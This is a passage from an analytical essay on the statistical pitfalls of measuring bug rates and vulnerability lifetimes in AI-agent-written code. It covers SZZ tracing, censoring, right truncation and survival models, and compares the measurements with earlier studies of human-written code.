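SZZ can't identify a bug until someone has fixed it, so a commit from last week looks clean even if it has bugs. Agents' commits are concentrated in recent months, so people have had less time, on average, to find and fix bugs in them than in human commits in the same repository.

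This alone could produce an odds ratio like the one in the 112,000-commit analysis. Suppose 20% of both human and agent commits contain a bug, and developers fix 10% of the remaining bugs each month. If the human commits are eight months old and the agent commits are four months old, SZZ will have flagged 11.4% of the human commits and 6.9% of the agent commits. The odds ratio is 0.57, even though agents and people introduce bugs at the same rate.

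These ages are invented, and the real gap may be smaller. But the post does not list commit date among its adjustments. Comparing commits from the same month and counting only bugs fixed within a set time after each commit would remove most of the problem.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing agents with people in the same period. Their finding that agents improved over time is more vulnerable to it, because they compared early agent pull requests with late ones. They collected data until 20 November 2025, and Codex, which made about three quarters of the merged agent pull requests in these projects, had launched only that May.

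The next table applies the same bug rates to a hypothetical project where agents were active for the last six months before data collection. It assumes that SZZ makes no errors and that each pull request was merged in the middle of its quarter.

| Quarter | Time for bugs to surface | Pull requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5.25 months | 8.5% |
| Second | 3.75 months | 6.5% |
| Third | 2.25 months | 4.2% |
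| Fourth | 0.75 months | 1.5% |

The flagged share falls by more than 80% even though the agents' work is no better at the end than at the start. In the study itself, the only significant drop was between the second and third quarters, so shorter follow-up may not fully explain the drop. But the study does not describe a fixed follow-up period, so the drop is weak evidence that agents or reviewers improved.

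### Agents that repair their own mistakes

The census counts only fixes made by people, so it leaves out any bug that a developer notices in an agent's code and asks the agent to repair. This matters because agents do a lot of fixing. In the same projects, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had bug-fix keywords in their messages, compared with 41.8% of human commits.

Suppose agents make 20% of a project's commits and cause 20 of its 100 bugs, a proportionate share. Agents fix 15 of their own bugs and 20 of the 80 that people caused. People fix the other 65, of which agents caused 5, or 7.7%. If each bug came from the file's previous commit, the census ratio would be 7.7 divided by 20, or about 0.38. OpenHands has the same ratio, but in this example it is low only because of who fixed which bugs.

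The census also found that the share of commits that fixed bugs rose in 18 of 20 projects that adopted Claude Code. This could mean that developers use the agent for maintenance, or that it creates more bugs to fix. Khosravani and Mockus prefer the first explanation because an agent's commits rarely come just before a human fix. The same gap weakens this argument, because human fixes would also rarely follow an agent's commits if agents created many bugs and then fixed them themselves.

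They checked their shortcut against ordinary line-by-line blame on 357 human fixes. In 99% of cases, the two methods agreed on whether an agent or a person had made the earlier change. But line-by-line blame pointed to an agent in only 1.1% of the fixes, or about four, so labeling every earlier change as a person's would have agreed just as often. Their data also lack 15% to 46% of recent commits, so the previous commit they found was often not the real one. They call these ratios their weakest evidence on code quality.

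The 112,000-commit analysis has a related problem, as its author notes. Some versions of SZZ never count a bug-fixing commit as the cause of another bug. Since agents make many fixes, this rule hides some of their mistakes. The author repeated every result with basic SZZ and treats a finding as real only if it holds there too. This check is sensible, but it doesn't help with bugs that nobody has fixed yet.

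The pull-request study selected fixes by keyword, so unlike the census, it doesn't miss fixes because of who wrote them. Its agent and human pull requests also changed similar numbers of lines. Its main weakness is the accuracy of the trace. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 for PyDriller's SZZ.

Errors that large can hide a real difference. Suppose 10% of human pull requests and 15% of agent ones introduce a bug, a ratio of 1.5. At a recall of 0.67, SZZ correctly flags 6.7% of human pull requests and 10% of agent ones. If precision is 0.39 for the human group, false alarms add 10.5 percentage points. If they add the same amount to the agent group, the totals are 17.2% and 20.5%, and the ratio shrinks to 1.2.

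Of the three analyses, this one still gives the most useful comparison. Its results make it unlikely that merged agent pull requests in popular Python projects cause several times as many quickly noticed bugs as human ones, but don't show that agents cause fewer. The lower figures in the other two analyses don't show this either, because late discovery of bugs would make agents look better than they are, as would repairs that the census missed.

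Even a reliable result for ordinary bugs would be weak evidence about vulnerabilities, which usually take longer to notice. A missing permission check, for example, doesn't interrupt honest users' work the way a crash does. If vulnerabilities were found at a steady rate and half of them took more than four years to find, as in the cryptographic libraries, only about 8% would be found within six months.

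## Turning traced dates into lifetimes

The average lifetime SZZ gives for repaired flaws doesn't show how long flaws usually last, because it leaves out every flaw that nobody has found yet. Survival analysis can account for flaws that are still in the code, but its standard methods need a record of those flaws, which SZZ doesn't provide.

### The survival curve

Let *T* be the lifetime of a flaw in months. The survival function *S*(*t*) is the probability that a flaw lasts longer than *t* months:

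*S*(*t*) = P(*T* > *t*)

The hazard *h*(*t*) is the rate at which flaws end at age *t*, among those that have lasted that long. If the hazard is the same at every age, lifetimes follow an exponential distribution:

*S*(*t*) = e^(−*ht*), with a mean lifetime of 1/*h*

A constant hazard of 0.02 a month gives a mean lifetime of 50 months. Real hazards probably change with a flaw's age. If people find the obvious flaws first, the remaining ones are harder to find, so the hazard falls.

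Suppose someone knows about all eight flaws that agents wrote in a project over the past year, including the four that the maintainers haven't found. The standard method for estimating *S*(*t*) assumes this complete knowledge, although it is unrealistic.

| Flaw | Months since it entered the code | Age when fixed |
|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 months |
| B | 4 | 3 months |
| C | 4 | Still open |
| D | 11 | 5 months |
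| E | 6 | Still open |
| F | 12 | 8 months |
| G | 10 | Still open |
| H | 12 | Still open |

The four open flaws are right-censored. Flaw C has lasted at least 4 months, and nobody knows how much longer it will last. Leaving it out, or treating it as if it ended today, would make flaws look too short-lived. The Kaplan-Meier estimator, published in 1958, instead counts each flaw for as long as the researcher has observed it:

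*Ŝ*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*ₖ / *n*ₖ) over every age *t*ₖ ≤ *t* at which a fix occurred

Here *d*ₖ is the number of flaws fixed at age *t*ₖ, and *n*ₖ is the number still open and under observation just before that age.

| Age | Open and observed | Fixed | Share that survive this step | Estimated survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 3 months | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.75 |
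| 5 months | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.60 |
| 8 months | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.40 |

Five flaws count at 5 months, because the maintainers had already fixed A and B, and C is only 4 months old. The estimated median lifetime is 8 months, the first age at which survival falls to half or below. The curve stops at 12 months, the age of the oldest flaws. The method also assumes that censoring is unrelated to how long a flaw would have lasted. That holds here if the project's newer flaws are no easier or harder to find than its older ones.

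### Unfinished cases and missing ones

A researcher who starts from fixes would trace only A, B, D and F and miss the other four flaws. None of the traced flaws is censored, so their Kaplan-Meier curve drops to 75%, 50%, 25% and then zero. The estimated median lifetime falls from 8 months to 3, and no flaw appears to last longer than 8 months.

This is right truncation, which means that the missing flaws have no row in the data and the researcher doesn't know how many there are. It differs from censoring, where a flaw has a row but its end date is missing.

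A larger example shows how severe the bias can be. Suppose that agents have introduced flaws at an even rate over the past 12 months, that lifetimes are exponential with a mean of 48 months, and that maintainers fix each flaw as soon as they find it. The chance that they have found a flaw introduced *a* months ago is 1 − e^(−*a*/48). Averaging this over all ages from 0 to 12 months gives:

share found = 1 − (48/12) × (1 − e^(−12/48)) ≈ 0.115

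So maintainers have found about 12% of the flaws. A lifetime of *t* months can appear among them only if the flaw entered the code at least *t* months ago, as a fraction (12 − *t*)/12 of all flaws did. The density of traced lifetimes is therefore proportional to e^(−*t*/48) × (12 − *t*), which has a mean of 3.8 months. The next table repeats the calculation for other true means.

| True mean lifetime | Share found so far | Mean lifetime of the found flaws |
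|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 57% | 2.9 months |
| 12 months | 37% | 3.4 months |
| 24 months | 21% | 3.7 months |
| 48 months | 12% | 3.8 months |
| 120 months | 5% | 3.9 months |

Once flaws last more than a year or two, the true mean lifetime can hardly be estimated from the traced mean. If lifetimes are exponentially distributed, the traced mean never exceeds 4 months, however long the true mean is. A very long-lived flaw is about equally likely to be found in any month of its first year, so the traced lifetimes depend almost entirely on how old the code is.

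If the true mean lifetime were 48 months instead of 24, the average lifetime of traced flaws would change by only about five days. With 78 traced flaws, the number on the Vibe Security Radar's list, the standard error of that average would be about 0.3 months, or nine days. Even with 1,200 flaws, the difference would be only about two standard errors. A Kaplan-Meier curve for the traced flaws would also be misleading, giving a median of 3.3 months when the true median is 33.

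The share of flaws found does fall sharply, from 21% to 12%, but calculating it requires knowing the number of unfound flaws. With that number, the mean lifetime would be easy to estimate. Out of 1,000 flaws, the 115 found ones would have been open for a total of about 442 months, and the other 885 for about 5,088 months so far. If lifetimes are exponential, the estimated mean is the total time divided by the number of fixes, which is 5,530 divided by 115, or about 48 months. About 92% of that total time comes from the unfound flaws, which are missing from SZZ's data.

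The bias is worse when the number of new flaws is growing. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* explains that truncation shortens observed delays most while an epidemic is growing, because many cases are too recent for a long delay to have ended. The amount of agent-written code has also been growing quickly. If the number of new flaws doubled every three months in the 48-month example, maintainers would have found 7% of the flaws, and the mean lifetime of those found would be 2.8 months.

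A study can account for censoring and still have truncated data. In *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, Przymus, Weiner and colleagues (2026) analysed 6,464 kernel vulnerabilities across six long-term versions of Linux. Their formulas treat a flaw as right-censored if a version had no fix for it by the end of the study. However, they excluded cases that lacked either an introducing or a fixing date, which left about 73% of the pairs of vulnerabilities and kernel versions. The kernel team also assigns CVE numbers by reviewing the commits that go into stable releases, so a flaw that nobody has fixed anywhere is unlikely to have a number. The method can therefore at best account for versions that have not yet received a known fix, but not for flaws that nobody has discovered.

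The one-year cutoff in *The Secret Life of CVEs* also truncates the data. It reduced the 97,700 pairs of projects and CVEs to 62,800 and forces the survival curve to reach zero by 365 days, however long the slower repairs took. The start of each lifetime is missing, although Przymus and colleagues call all their observations right-censored, which would mean that the end is missing. The Kaplan-Meier estimator corrects only for missing ends.

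Some fixed flaws are also missing. *An Empirical Study on Android-related Vulnerabilities* could find a fixing commit for only 201 of 660 vulnerabilities, partly because many fixes were in components from other companies.

Researchers who predict which parts of a program contain defects have a similar problem. *On the Need of Removing Last Releases of Data* (Ahluwalia, 2020) describes "dormant" defects, which are discovered several releases after they are introduced. Until then, a class (a unit of code) whose only defects are dormant looks clean. *The Impact of Dormant Defects on Defect Prediction* (2021) points out that this can only undercount defective classes, since a later discovery can change a class's label from clean to defective but never the reverse.

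Ahluwalia's remedy, dropping the most recent releases, made the predictions significantly more accurate, but it does little to correct lifetime estimates when all the code is new. In the 48-month example, dropping every flaw introduced in the last six months raises the mean traced lifetime only from 3.8 to 4.5 months.

### Counting backwards from the longest lifetime

Statisticians worked on this problem early in the AIDS epidemic. *Nonparametric Analysis of Truncated Survival-Data, with Application to AIDS* (Lagakos, Barraj and DeGruttola, 1988) analyzes how long AIDS took to develop in people infected by blood transfusions. The transfusion gave the date of infection, but people entered the data only after developing AIDS, and nobody knew how many others were infected. *Regression Models for Right Truncated Data with Applications to AIDS Incubation Times* (Kalbfleisch and Lawless, 1991)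 describes the general case, in which researchers learn of a person through a second event and then look up the date of the first. SZZ likewise starts from a fix and traces back to the commit that introduced the flaw.

Lagakos and colleagues solved part of the problem by reversing time, which turns right truncation into left truncation. Under left truncation, a case enters the data only if it has already lasted long enough. Kaplan and Meier had shown in 1958 that their estimator could handle left truncation, but Keiding and Gill remark in *Random Truncation Models and Markov Processes* that many later authors overlooked that part of the paper.

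The reversed estimator starts at the longest traced lifetime and works down. At each lifetime *j*, it uses only flaws that lasted *j* months or less and entered the code at least *j* months before data collection. Newer flaws are left out of that step because they could not yet have shown a lifetime of *j*. The estimated share of flaws with lifetimes up to *t* is:

*F̂*(*t*) = product of (1 − *D*ⱼ / *M*ⱼ) over every lifetime *j* > *t*

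*D*ⱼ is the number of flaws that lasted exactly *j* months, and *M*ⱼ is the number that meet both conditions. For the four fixed flaws in the small project:

| Lifetime *j* | Flaws that count | *D*ⱼ / *M*ⱼ | Estimated share shorter than *j* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | A, D, F | 1/3 | 67% |
| 5 months | A, D | 1/2 | 33% |
| 3 months | A, B | 1/2 | 17% |
| 2 months | A | 1/1 | 0% |

The first two steps leave out flaw B because it entered the code only 4 months ago. The next table compares the result with the earlier estimates.

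| Age | Fixed by then: all eight flaws known | Fixed by then: ordinary estimate from four | Fixed by then: reversed estimate from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 13% | 25% | 17% |
| 3 months | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 months | 40% | 75% | 67% |
| 8 months | 60% | 100% | 100% |

The reversed estimate corrects for the shortage of long lifetimes among the traced flaws, but its percentages refer only to flaws that end within 12 months, the longest lifetime anyone could have observed. If the researcher knew that 60% of all flaws end within that time, multiplying these percentages by 0.6 would give 10%, 20%, 40% and 60%, close to the estimates from all eight.

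The traced data contain no information about that 60%. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* (Seaman, Presanis and Jackson, 2021) shows that the missing share cancels out of the equation that describes such data. The dates in a sample would follow the same pattern whether every flaw ended within 12 months or only one in a thousand did.

In the 48-month example, a perfect reversed estimate would raise the mean from 3.8 months to 5.8, the true mean for flaws that end within a year. If the true mean for all flaws were 24 months instead, the estimate would be 5.5 months, so the two cases would still be hard to tell apart.

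The estimator needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it does need three other things to hold:

- Lifetimes must not depend on when the flaw entered the code. This is doubtful now that AI systems search for flaws, because a flaw written in early 2026 faced better search tools in its first months than one written a year earlier.
- Every flaw fixed before data collection must be equally likely to enter the sample, whatever its lifetime. Ghost commits break this rule if missing checks last longer than other flaws.
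- The introduction dates must be right, because they determine both the lifetime and the longest lifetime that could have been observed for that flaw.

The *coxrt vignette*, the guide to a software package for truncated data, suggests testing the first assumption with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation test.

The estimates can also be imprecise, because only the oldest flaws contribute to the first steps, and an error there carries through to every shorter lifetime. Seaman and colleagues therefore recommend lowering the limit until enough cases could have reached it. In data on 304 early COVID-19 deaths, they used a limit of 31 days instead of the possible 64, so that at least 20 people had been ill long enough to count. Agents wrote far less code at the start of 2025 than a year later, so a study of their flaws would probably have to lower its limit too.

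### Assuming a shape for the tail

To estimate lifetimes longer than the observation period, researchers have to assume how the curve continues. They choose a family of distributions, such as the exponential, and find the member that best fits the traced cases. For a flaw with lifetime *t* that entered the code *r* months before data collection, the fit uses:

*f*(*t*) / *F*(*r*)

The numerator is the probability density at *t*, and the denominator is the chance that the flaw would have ended in time to enter the data. Leaving out the denominator gives the biased estimate.

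Leroy, Dauxois and colleagues (2014), in *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases*, used this method on 64 French patients who developed lymphoma after taking drugs for arthritis and similar diseases. Patients entered the database only after the cancer had appeared. The researchers tried three distributions: an exponential, which has a constant hazard; a Weibull, which allows the hazard to rise or fall steadily; and a log-logistic, which allows it to rise and then fall.

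| Assumed shape | Mean delay, ignoring truncation | Mean delay, allowing for truncation | 95% interval for the corrected mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 135 weeks | 581 weeks | 264 to 7,528 |
| Weibull | 135 weeks | 193 weeks | 150 to 432 |
| Log-logistic | 171 weeks | 567 weeks | 207 to 1.8 trillion |

All three corrected means are longer than the uncorrected ones, so ignoring truncation was clearly wrong. But the same 64 cases give a mean of under four years or over eleven, depending on the assumed shape of the curve. The Weibull curve fitted best over the observed range, but a good fit there does not establish the shape beyond it, as the COVID-19 data show. In that sample, the average delay from symptoms to death was 7.1 days, and 2% of delays exceeded 30 days. Among everyone who would eventually die, the estimated share of delays over 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%, depending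 on the model and fitting method. Two of the shapes that Seaman and colleagues fitted looked much alike over the observed range but diverged beyond it.

Estimates of the AIDS incubation period varied widely too. Medley, Anderson and Cox (1987) estimated it at 8.23 years for adults in *Incubation period of AIDS in patients infected via blood transfusion*. Two earlier analyses had put the mean at 4.5 and 15 years.

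Leroy and colleagues also ran simulations that resemble the 48-month example, with exponential delays and evenly spread start dates. When only a quarter of all delays were shorter than the longest observable one (the share is 22% in the 48-month example), the uncorrected method overestimated the hazard elevenfold. With 100 cases, the corrected method overestimated it by 60% on average, and the algorithm failed to find a best fit in 224 of 1,000 runs. With 500 cases, the average error fell to 14% and the number of failures to 79.

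For exponential lifetimes, these failures happen because the estimate depends entirely on a small difference between two averages. If flaws lasted almost forever, the few that were found would have lifetimes spread evenly over the time available to each, so their average lifetime would be half the average time available. Shorter true lifetimes pull the average below half. In the 48-month example, the found flaws last 3.84 months on average, and half the time available to them averages 3.96 months, a difference of less than four days. In about a third of samples of 78 flaws, chance would eliminate this difference, and the best-fitting mean lifetime would be infinite.

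Researchers can estimate lifetimes better if they know how many flaws were introduced in each period. They can approximate this by counting the marked agent commits a project merged each month and assuming that new flaws followed the same pattern. If a project merged many of these commits last winter but few flaws from that period have been fixed, long lifetimes become more plausible. Seaman and colleagues calculated that ignoring a known pattern of start dates could lose as much information as discarding 42% of the sample. The approach depends on flaws per commit staying constant, which may be wrong if agents improved.

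Flaws may also be of two kinds. Suppose half are easy to find and last a few months, while the rest last for decades. During the first year or two, nearly all the traced flaws would be the easy ones, and a single exponential or Weibull curve fitted to them would miss the other half. Seaman and colleagues give a similar warning about seriously ill patients whom ventilators keep alive for a long time.

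### Comparing two groups

To compare flaws written by agents and people, researchers often use the Cox model:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(*βz*)

In such a comparison, *z* is 1 for an agent's flaw and 0 for a person's, *h*₀(*t*) is the hazard for people's flaws, and e^*β* is the hazard ratio. *h*₀(*t*) can take any shape, and researchers can add other factors, such as the programming language. The model assumes that the hazard ratio is the same at every age. If reviewers caught agents' flaws unusually quickly in the first week and unusually slowly afterwards, a single ratio would not show either difference.

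Truncation weakens the comparison even if the assumption holds. Suppose people's flaws last 48 months on average and agents' flaws last 24, a hazard ratio of 2, and both groups entered the code evenly over the past year. The traced means would be 3.8 and 3.7 months, so the ratio would appear to be about 1.04. The *coxrt vignette* shows the same effect in a simulation with a true ratio of 7.4, where the two groups looked almost identical when the observation period was short enough.

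If the groups' code differs in age, truncation can create a difference in measured lifetimes where none exists. Suppose that flaws in both groups last 48 months on average, but people introduced theirs evenly over the past ten years and agents over the past year. The mean traced lifetime would be 26 months for people's flaws and 3.8 for agents', so maintainers would seem to find agents' flaws about seven times as fast.

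One correction gives more weight to lifetimes that were less likely to enter the data. If flaws entered the code evenly over 12 months, three quarters of them are old enough for a 3-month lifetime to be observed, but only a quarter are old enough for a 9-month one. A traced flaw that lasted 3 months therefore counts as 1.33 flaws, and one that lasted 9 months counts as 4. Weighting can't correct for lifetimes over 12 months, because none are in the data. The method works only if no flaws last that long or the researcher supplies the share that do in one of the groups.

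The vignette applies this correction to AIDS patients infected from 1983 onwards, whose incubation times could be observed only up to 3.5 years. The hazard ratio between two age groups was 3.2 assuming no incubation lasted longer than 3.5 years, and 7.7 assuming 55% did in the reference group. A study of agents' flaws could also report a range of results, based on different assumptions about how many flaws last longer than the study can observe.

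Kalbfleisch and Lawless avoid the unknown share by comparing hazards in reversed time. This comparison requires no assumption about the tail and can test whether two groups' lifetimes differ, but the resulting number is not an ordinary hazard ratio. A difference within the first year may not continue in later years.

### Flaws that end without anyone finding them

Maintainers sometimes remove a vulnerability by accident. Suppose a programmer replaces the download feature from the first example with a call to a cloud storage service. The unchecked file path disappears with the old code. Nobody knew it was dangerous, so the commit message doesn't mention a vulnerability and the project publishes no advisory. SZZ therefore has no fixing commit to start from. Customers still running an older release remain exposed and have no particular reason to update.

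In survival analysis, knowing repair and accidental deletion are competing risks, because whichever happens first prevents the other. Each has its own hazard, and their sum determines how long flaws last. The cumulative incidence of knowing repair is the share of all flaws that maintainers have knowingly fixed by age *t*:

*F*_fix(*t*) = ∫₀ᵗ *S*(*u*) × *h*_fix(*u*) d*u*

At each age *u*, the formula multiplies the share of flaws still present, *S*(*u*), by the hazard of a knowing repair.

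If the hazard is 0.02 a month for knowing repair and 0.03 for accidental deletion, flaws last 20 months on average, and maintainers eventually fix 40% of them knowingly. They fix 33% knowingly within the first 36 months. A researcher who treated deletions as censored and used the Kaplan-Meier method would put the 36-month figure at 51%, because the method estimates the share that maintainers would fix if nobody deleted flawed code.

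Frequent rewriting can also make maintainers look better at finding flaws. Suppose another project has the same repair hazard of 0.02, but its agents rewrite code so often that the deletion hazard is 0.08. Even with unlimited follow-up, the flaws its maintainers knowingly repaired would have lasted 10 months on average, compared with 20 in the first project. Deletion, not better detection, would have caused this real drop in lifetimes. The maintainers would eventually find only 20% of the flaws, compared with 40% in the first project.

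Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, apply competing-risks analysis to lines of code. They follow lines written by agents and people from the merge onwards, and record whether a bug fix, security fix, refactoring or other type of commit ended each one. Lines still unchanged at the end of the study are censored, so truncation isn't a problem. They compare the groups with the Fine-Gray model, which is related to the Cox model and estimates how authorship affects the cumulative incidence of each ending. The type of commit isn't enough to show whether a vulnerability is gone, because a refactoring may remove the flaw or merely move it.

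Statisticians also have methods for competing risks in truncated data, but according to Seaman and colleagues, these need a sample that includes every type of ending. A list of security fixes includes only one type. The list also omits some deliberate repairs because developers may fix a vulnerability without saying so, which Przymus and colleagues call silent repair in *The Secret Life of CVEs*.

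### From the fix date to the date of discovery

Even when maintainers knowingly fix a flaw, the code lifetime is only an upper limit on the unnoticed time, because someone discovered the flaw before the fix. The discovery is left-censored, which means it happened at some unknown point before a known date. A dated report lowers the upper limit, because discovery came no later than the report. If someone deleted the flaw by accident, the unnoticed time is right-censored at the deletion, provided no attacker had already found the flaw.

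Models that assume a shape for the distribution can use such ranges. If the flaw went unnoticed for between *t*₁ and *t*₂, the density *f*(*t*) in the earlier formula becomes *F*(*t*₂) − *F*(*t*₁), the probability of falling in that range. With only a fix date, *t*₁ is zero and *t*₂ is the whole code lifetime. The denominator stays the same because the flaw still enters the data only when someone fixes it. Deriving the denominator therefore also requires an assumption about how long fixes take after discovery.

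The upper limit does not hold if SZZ traced the flaw to a commit that was too recent. The query flaw went unreported for 250 days, but the limit would be 160 days if the trace stopped at the commit that renamed the table.

It can also fail when developers fix a vulnerability without realising that it is one. The Linux kernel team, for instance, assigns CVE numbers only after developers have written the fixes. Someone had noticed each of those bugs before the fix, but people may have recognised it as a vulnerability only afterwards. If unnoticed time lasts until someone recognises the vulnerability, it may then be longer than the code lifetime.

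## Choosing a comparison: how long vulnerabilities lasted before agents

To judge whether 200 days is a long time for an agent's flaw to last, we need to compare it with similar flaws written by people. Researchers have been measuring the lifetimes of such flaws for about twenty years, and their typical figures range from a year and a half to more than four years. Much of the variation comes from how they measured lifetimes and how old the code was. Agent-written code is younger than almost all of the code they studied.

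### Measurements from mostly human code

*Milk or Wine* (2006) is the oldest of these measurements and dates vulnerabilities the most carefully. Ozment and Schechter read old versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers have long prioritised security, to find when 140 vulnerabilities had entered the code. They used the first report or the first attempted repair, whichever came earlier, as the end date, to approximate when each vulnerability was discovered. Of the 140, 87 were already in version 2.3, the first version they studied, which was released in May 1998. People took 961 days from that release, or about 2.6 years, to find half of the 87.

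Reading enough code to find the commit that introduced each flaw is impractical for thousands of flaws, so Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) estimated the commit's date instead in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* They ran blame on the lines a fix deleted and on the lines around certain additions, then averaged the dates of the commits it returned, weighting each commit by how often it appeared. If blame returns a commit from day 0 three times and a commit from day 400 once, the estimate is day 100. They tested this method on 1,171 vulnerabilities whose introducing commits researchers or project teams had already identified. The estimated lifetimes were 117 days too long on average, and the errors had a standard deviation of more than 900 days. An estimate for a single flaw is therefore nearly useless, but the errors largely cancel out over several hundred flaws. Across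 5,436 vulnerabilities in 11 C and C++ projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Chromium, the mean estimated lifetime was 1,501 days and the median was 1,078.

Iannone, Guadagni and colleagues, in *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities*, covered many more projects in less depth. They traced 3,663 vulnerabilities in 1,096 GitHub projects with a variant of SZZ that also blames up to three lines on each side of added code. The median lifetime was 511 days and the mean was 948. Two of them checked a sample of 376 links between a vulnerability and a blamed commit and found that 68% were correct. Tangled fixes caused most of the errors. Farhang, Kirdan and colleagues (2019), in *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?*, used SZZ on 549 Android vulnerabilities and got a mean lifetime of 883 or 1,350 days, depending on which candidate commit they counted from.

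GitHub's figure of 218 weeks undetected is calculated from the version ranges in advisories, which usually start too early. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), the security part of the same Octoverse report, gives even longer times from introduction to fix, with seven years for Ruby packages and five for JavaScript packages. *The Secret Life of CVEs*, by Przymus and colleagues, reports a much shorter median of 34 days, measured only from when a flaw becomes public.

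| Code studied | Clock starts | Clock stops | Typical lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD | Release of version 2.3 | First report or repair | Median of at least 961 days |
| 11 C and C++ projects | First introducing commit, or an estimate of its date | Last fixing commit | Mean 1,501 days, median 1,078 |
| 1,096 GitHub projects | Last commit that contributed to the flaw | Last fixing commit | Mean 948 days, median 511 |
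| Android | Latest or earliest blamed commit | Security bulletin | Mean 883 or 1,350 days |
| Packages in six ecosystems | Earliest version listed as affected | Disclosure | 1,526 days (218 weeks) |
| Projects that cite CVE numbers | First public sign of the CVE | Last commit that cites it | Median 34 days |

### Where the differences come from

The choice of starting commit can change the measured lifetime by years. In the Android data, it changes the mean lifetime of the same 549 flaws by 467 days. Sometimes several dates are defensible. Alexopoulos and colleagues describe a Linux flaw, CVE-2019-10207, in which the Bluetooth drivers of several manufacturers lacked the same check. Five commits over eight years introduced the flaw, one driver at a time.

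Iannone and colleagues measured each vulnerability's lifetime from the last commit that contributed to it. About 61% of their vulnerabilities had more than one such commit, and in those cases the first came 1,520 days before the last on average. Counting from the first commit would add about 930 days to the mean lifetime, raising it from 948 days to almost 1,900. Some of that increase would be false, since about a third of the blamed commits had nothing to do with the flaw.

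Always choosing the latest blamed commit tends to underestimate how long a vulnerability lasted. When Alexopoulos and colleagues compared this rule with the known dates, its estimates were 347 days too short on average, against a true mean of 1,248 days. The shortfall was 324 days for the Linux kernel and 600 for the Apache web server, so a fixed correction would not work for every project. Even within Chromium, a correction that fitted fixes made before 2014 left the estimates for later ones 229 days too short.

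The choice of end date also affects how long flaws appear to last. Farhang and colleagues found that Google published its Android bulletins an average of 62 days after the last fixing commit. For fixes from the chip maker Qualcomm or the Linux kernel, the delay was more than 300 days. If a researcher used the bulletin date for one group of flaws and the commit date for another, the first group would seem to last two to ten months longer.

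Some studies report means and others medians, and a few very old flaws can pull the mean far above the median. One vulnerability in the networking program PPP lasted 7,568 days, more than 20 years. The median is about 72% of the mean in the C and C++ projects and 54% in the larger GitHub sample. Comparing one study's median with another's mean would therefore show a large gap even if the flaws lasted equally long.

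The mean lifetime also differed greatly between projects. It was 758 days in Chromium and 3,169 in the network tool tcpdump. Alexopoulos and colleagues compared lifetimes with the average age of the code in four projects and found that the two moved closely together. Both rose over the years in Chromium, Linux and the Apache web server, and fell slightly in Firefox. Among Linux flaws with known dates, the mean lifetime of those fixed in a given year rose by 155 days per year from 2011 to 2020.

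Alexopoulos and colleagues think that increase more likely came from people adding flaws at a similar rate while the code around them aged than from developers removing flaws faster than they added them. Faster removal would be good news, and it would also raise the average age of fixed flaws because fewer young ones would be left to find. But it would change the mix of young and old flaws, and the lifetimes kept the same exponential shape while their mean grew.

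All of these averages also leave out flaws that nobody had found. The OpenBSD data allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. Ozment and Schechter fitted a model to the intervals between reports and estimated that people had found 67.6% of the original flaws after seven and a half years. If so, the 87 known flaws came from a total of about 129. It took nearly four and a half years to find half of those 129 flaws, compared with 2.6 years to find half of the 87.

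### Why old averages do not fit young code

If Ozment and Schechter had stopped collecting data in May 2000, when version 2.3 was two years old, they would have reported a median lifetime of less than a year. According to their records, people had found 27 of the 87 flaws by then, and half of those 27 within the first year. The same code and flaws later gave a median of more than two and a half years.

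Most agent-written code is now at that early stage or an earlier one. If agents' flaws had the same exponential lifetime distribution as those in the C and C++ projects, with a mean of 1,501 days, and had entered the code evenly over the past two years, right truncation would reduce the mean lifetime of the traced flaws to about 224 days.

The rate of discovery may also be different when code is new. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examines this "honeymoon effect" by studying the period from a version's release to the disclosure of its fourth vulnerability. If searchers need time to become familiar with new code, extrapolating from the first year's discovery rate would make flaws look longer-lived than they are.

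The older samples also contain little code from new projects. In Iannone and colleagues' data, 84% of the commits that contributed to a vulnerability came more than a year after the project began. Such samples may be a reasonable comparison for an agent working on an established library, but they are a poor one for an application that an agent recently wrote from scratch and that few people have examined.

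### Matching the repository, the age and the months

A fairer comparison uses flaws that agents and people introduced into the same repository in the same month. At any later date, both sets of flaws are the same age, and the same maintainers have had the same tools to find them.

Ozment and Schechter did part of this by observing each OpenBSD version for the same length of time. They counted the vulnerabilities reported within four years of a version's release and divided that count by the amount of new or changed code in that version.

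| OpenBSD version | New or changed code, millions of lines | Flaws reported within four years | Flaws per million lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 (all existing code) | 10.14 | 59 | 5.8 |
| 2.4 | 0.42 | 9 | 21.4 |
| 2.5 | 0.28 | 4 | 14.3 |
| 2.6 | 1.05 | 8 | 7.6 |
| 2.7 | 0.77 | 6 | 7.8 |
| 2.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.9 | 2.23 | 4 | 1.8 |
| 3.0 | 0.63 | 5 | 7.9 |

Without the four-year limit, version 2.3 would have had an extra three and a half years to accumulate reports. But code of the same age can still get different amounts of scrutiny. Version 2.4 added the encryption library OpenSSL and a program for exchanging keys, which are obvious places to look for vulnerabilities. Similarly, if people write the login code themselves and give agents the settings page, those looking for vulnerabilities will probably examine the login code more closely. A study should therefore compare code that is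 similar in purpose as well as age.

Comparing flaws of the same age isn't enough when search tools improve. Suppose searchers found 1% of the remaining flaws each month until the end of March 2026 and 3% each month after that, regardless of who wrote them.

| Flaws introduced at the start of | Written by | Found within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | People | 11% |
| November 2025 | People | 23% |
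| November 2025 | Agents | 23% |

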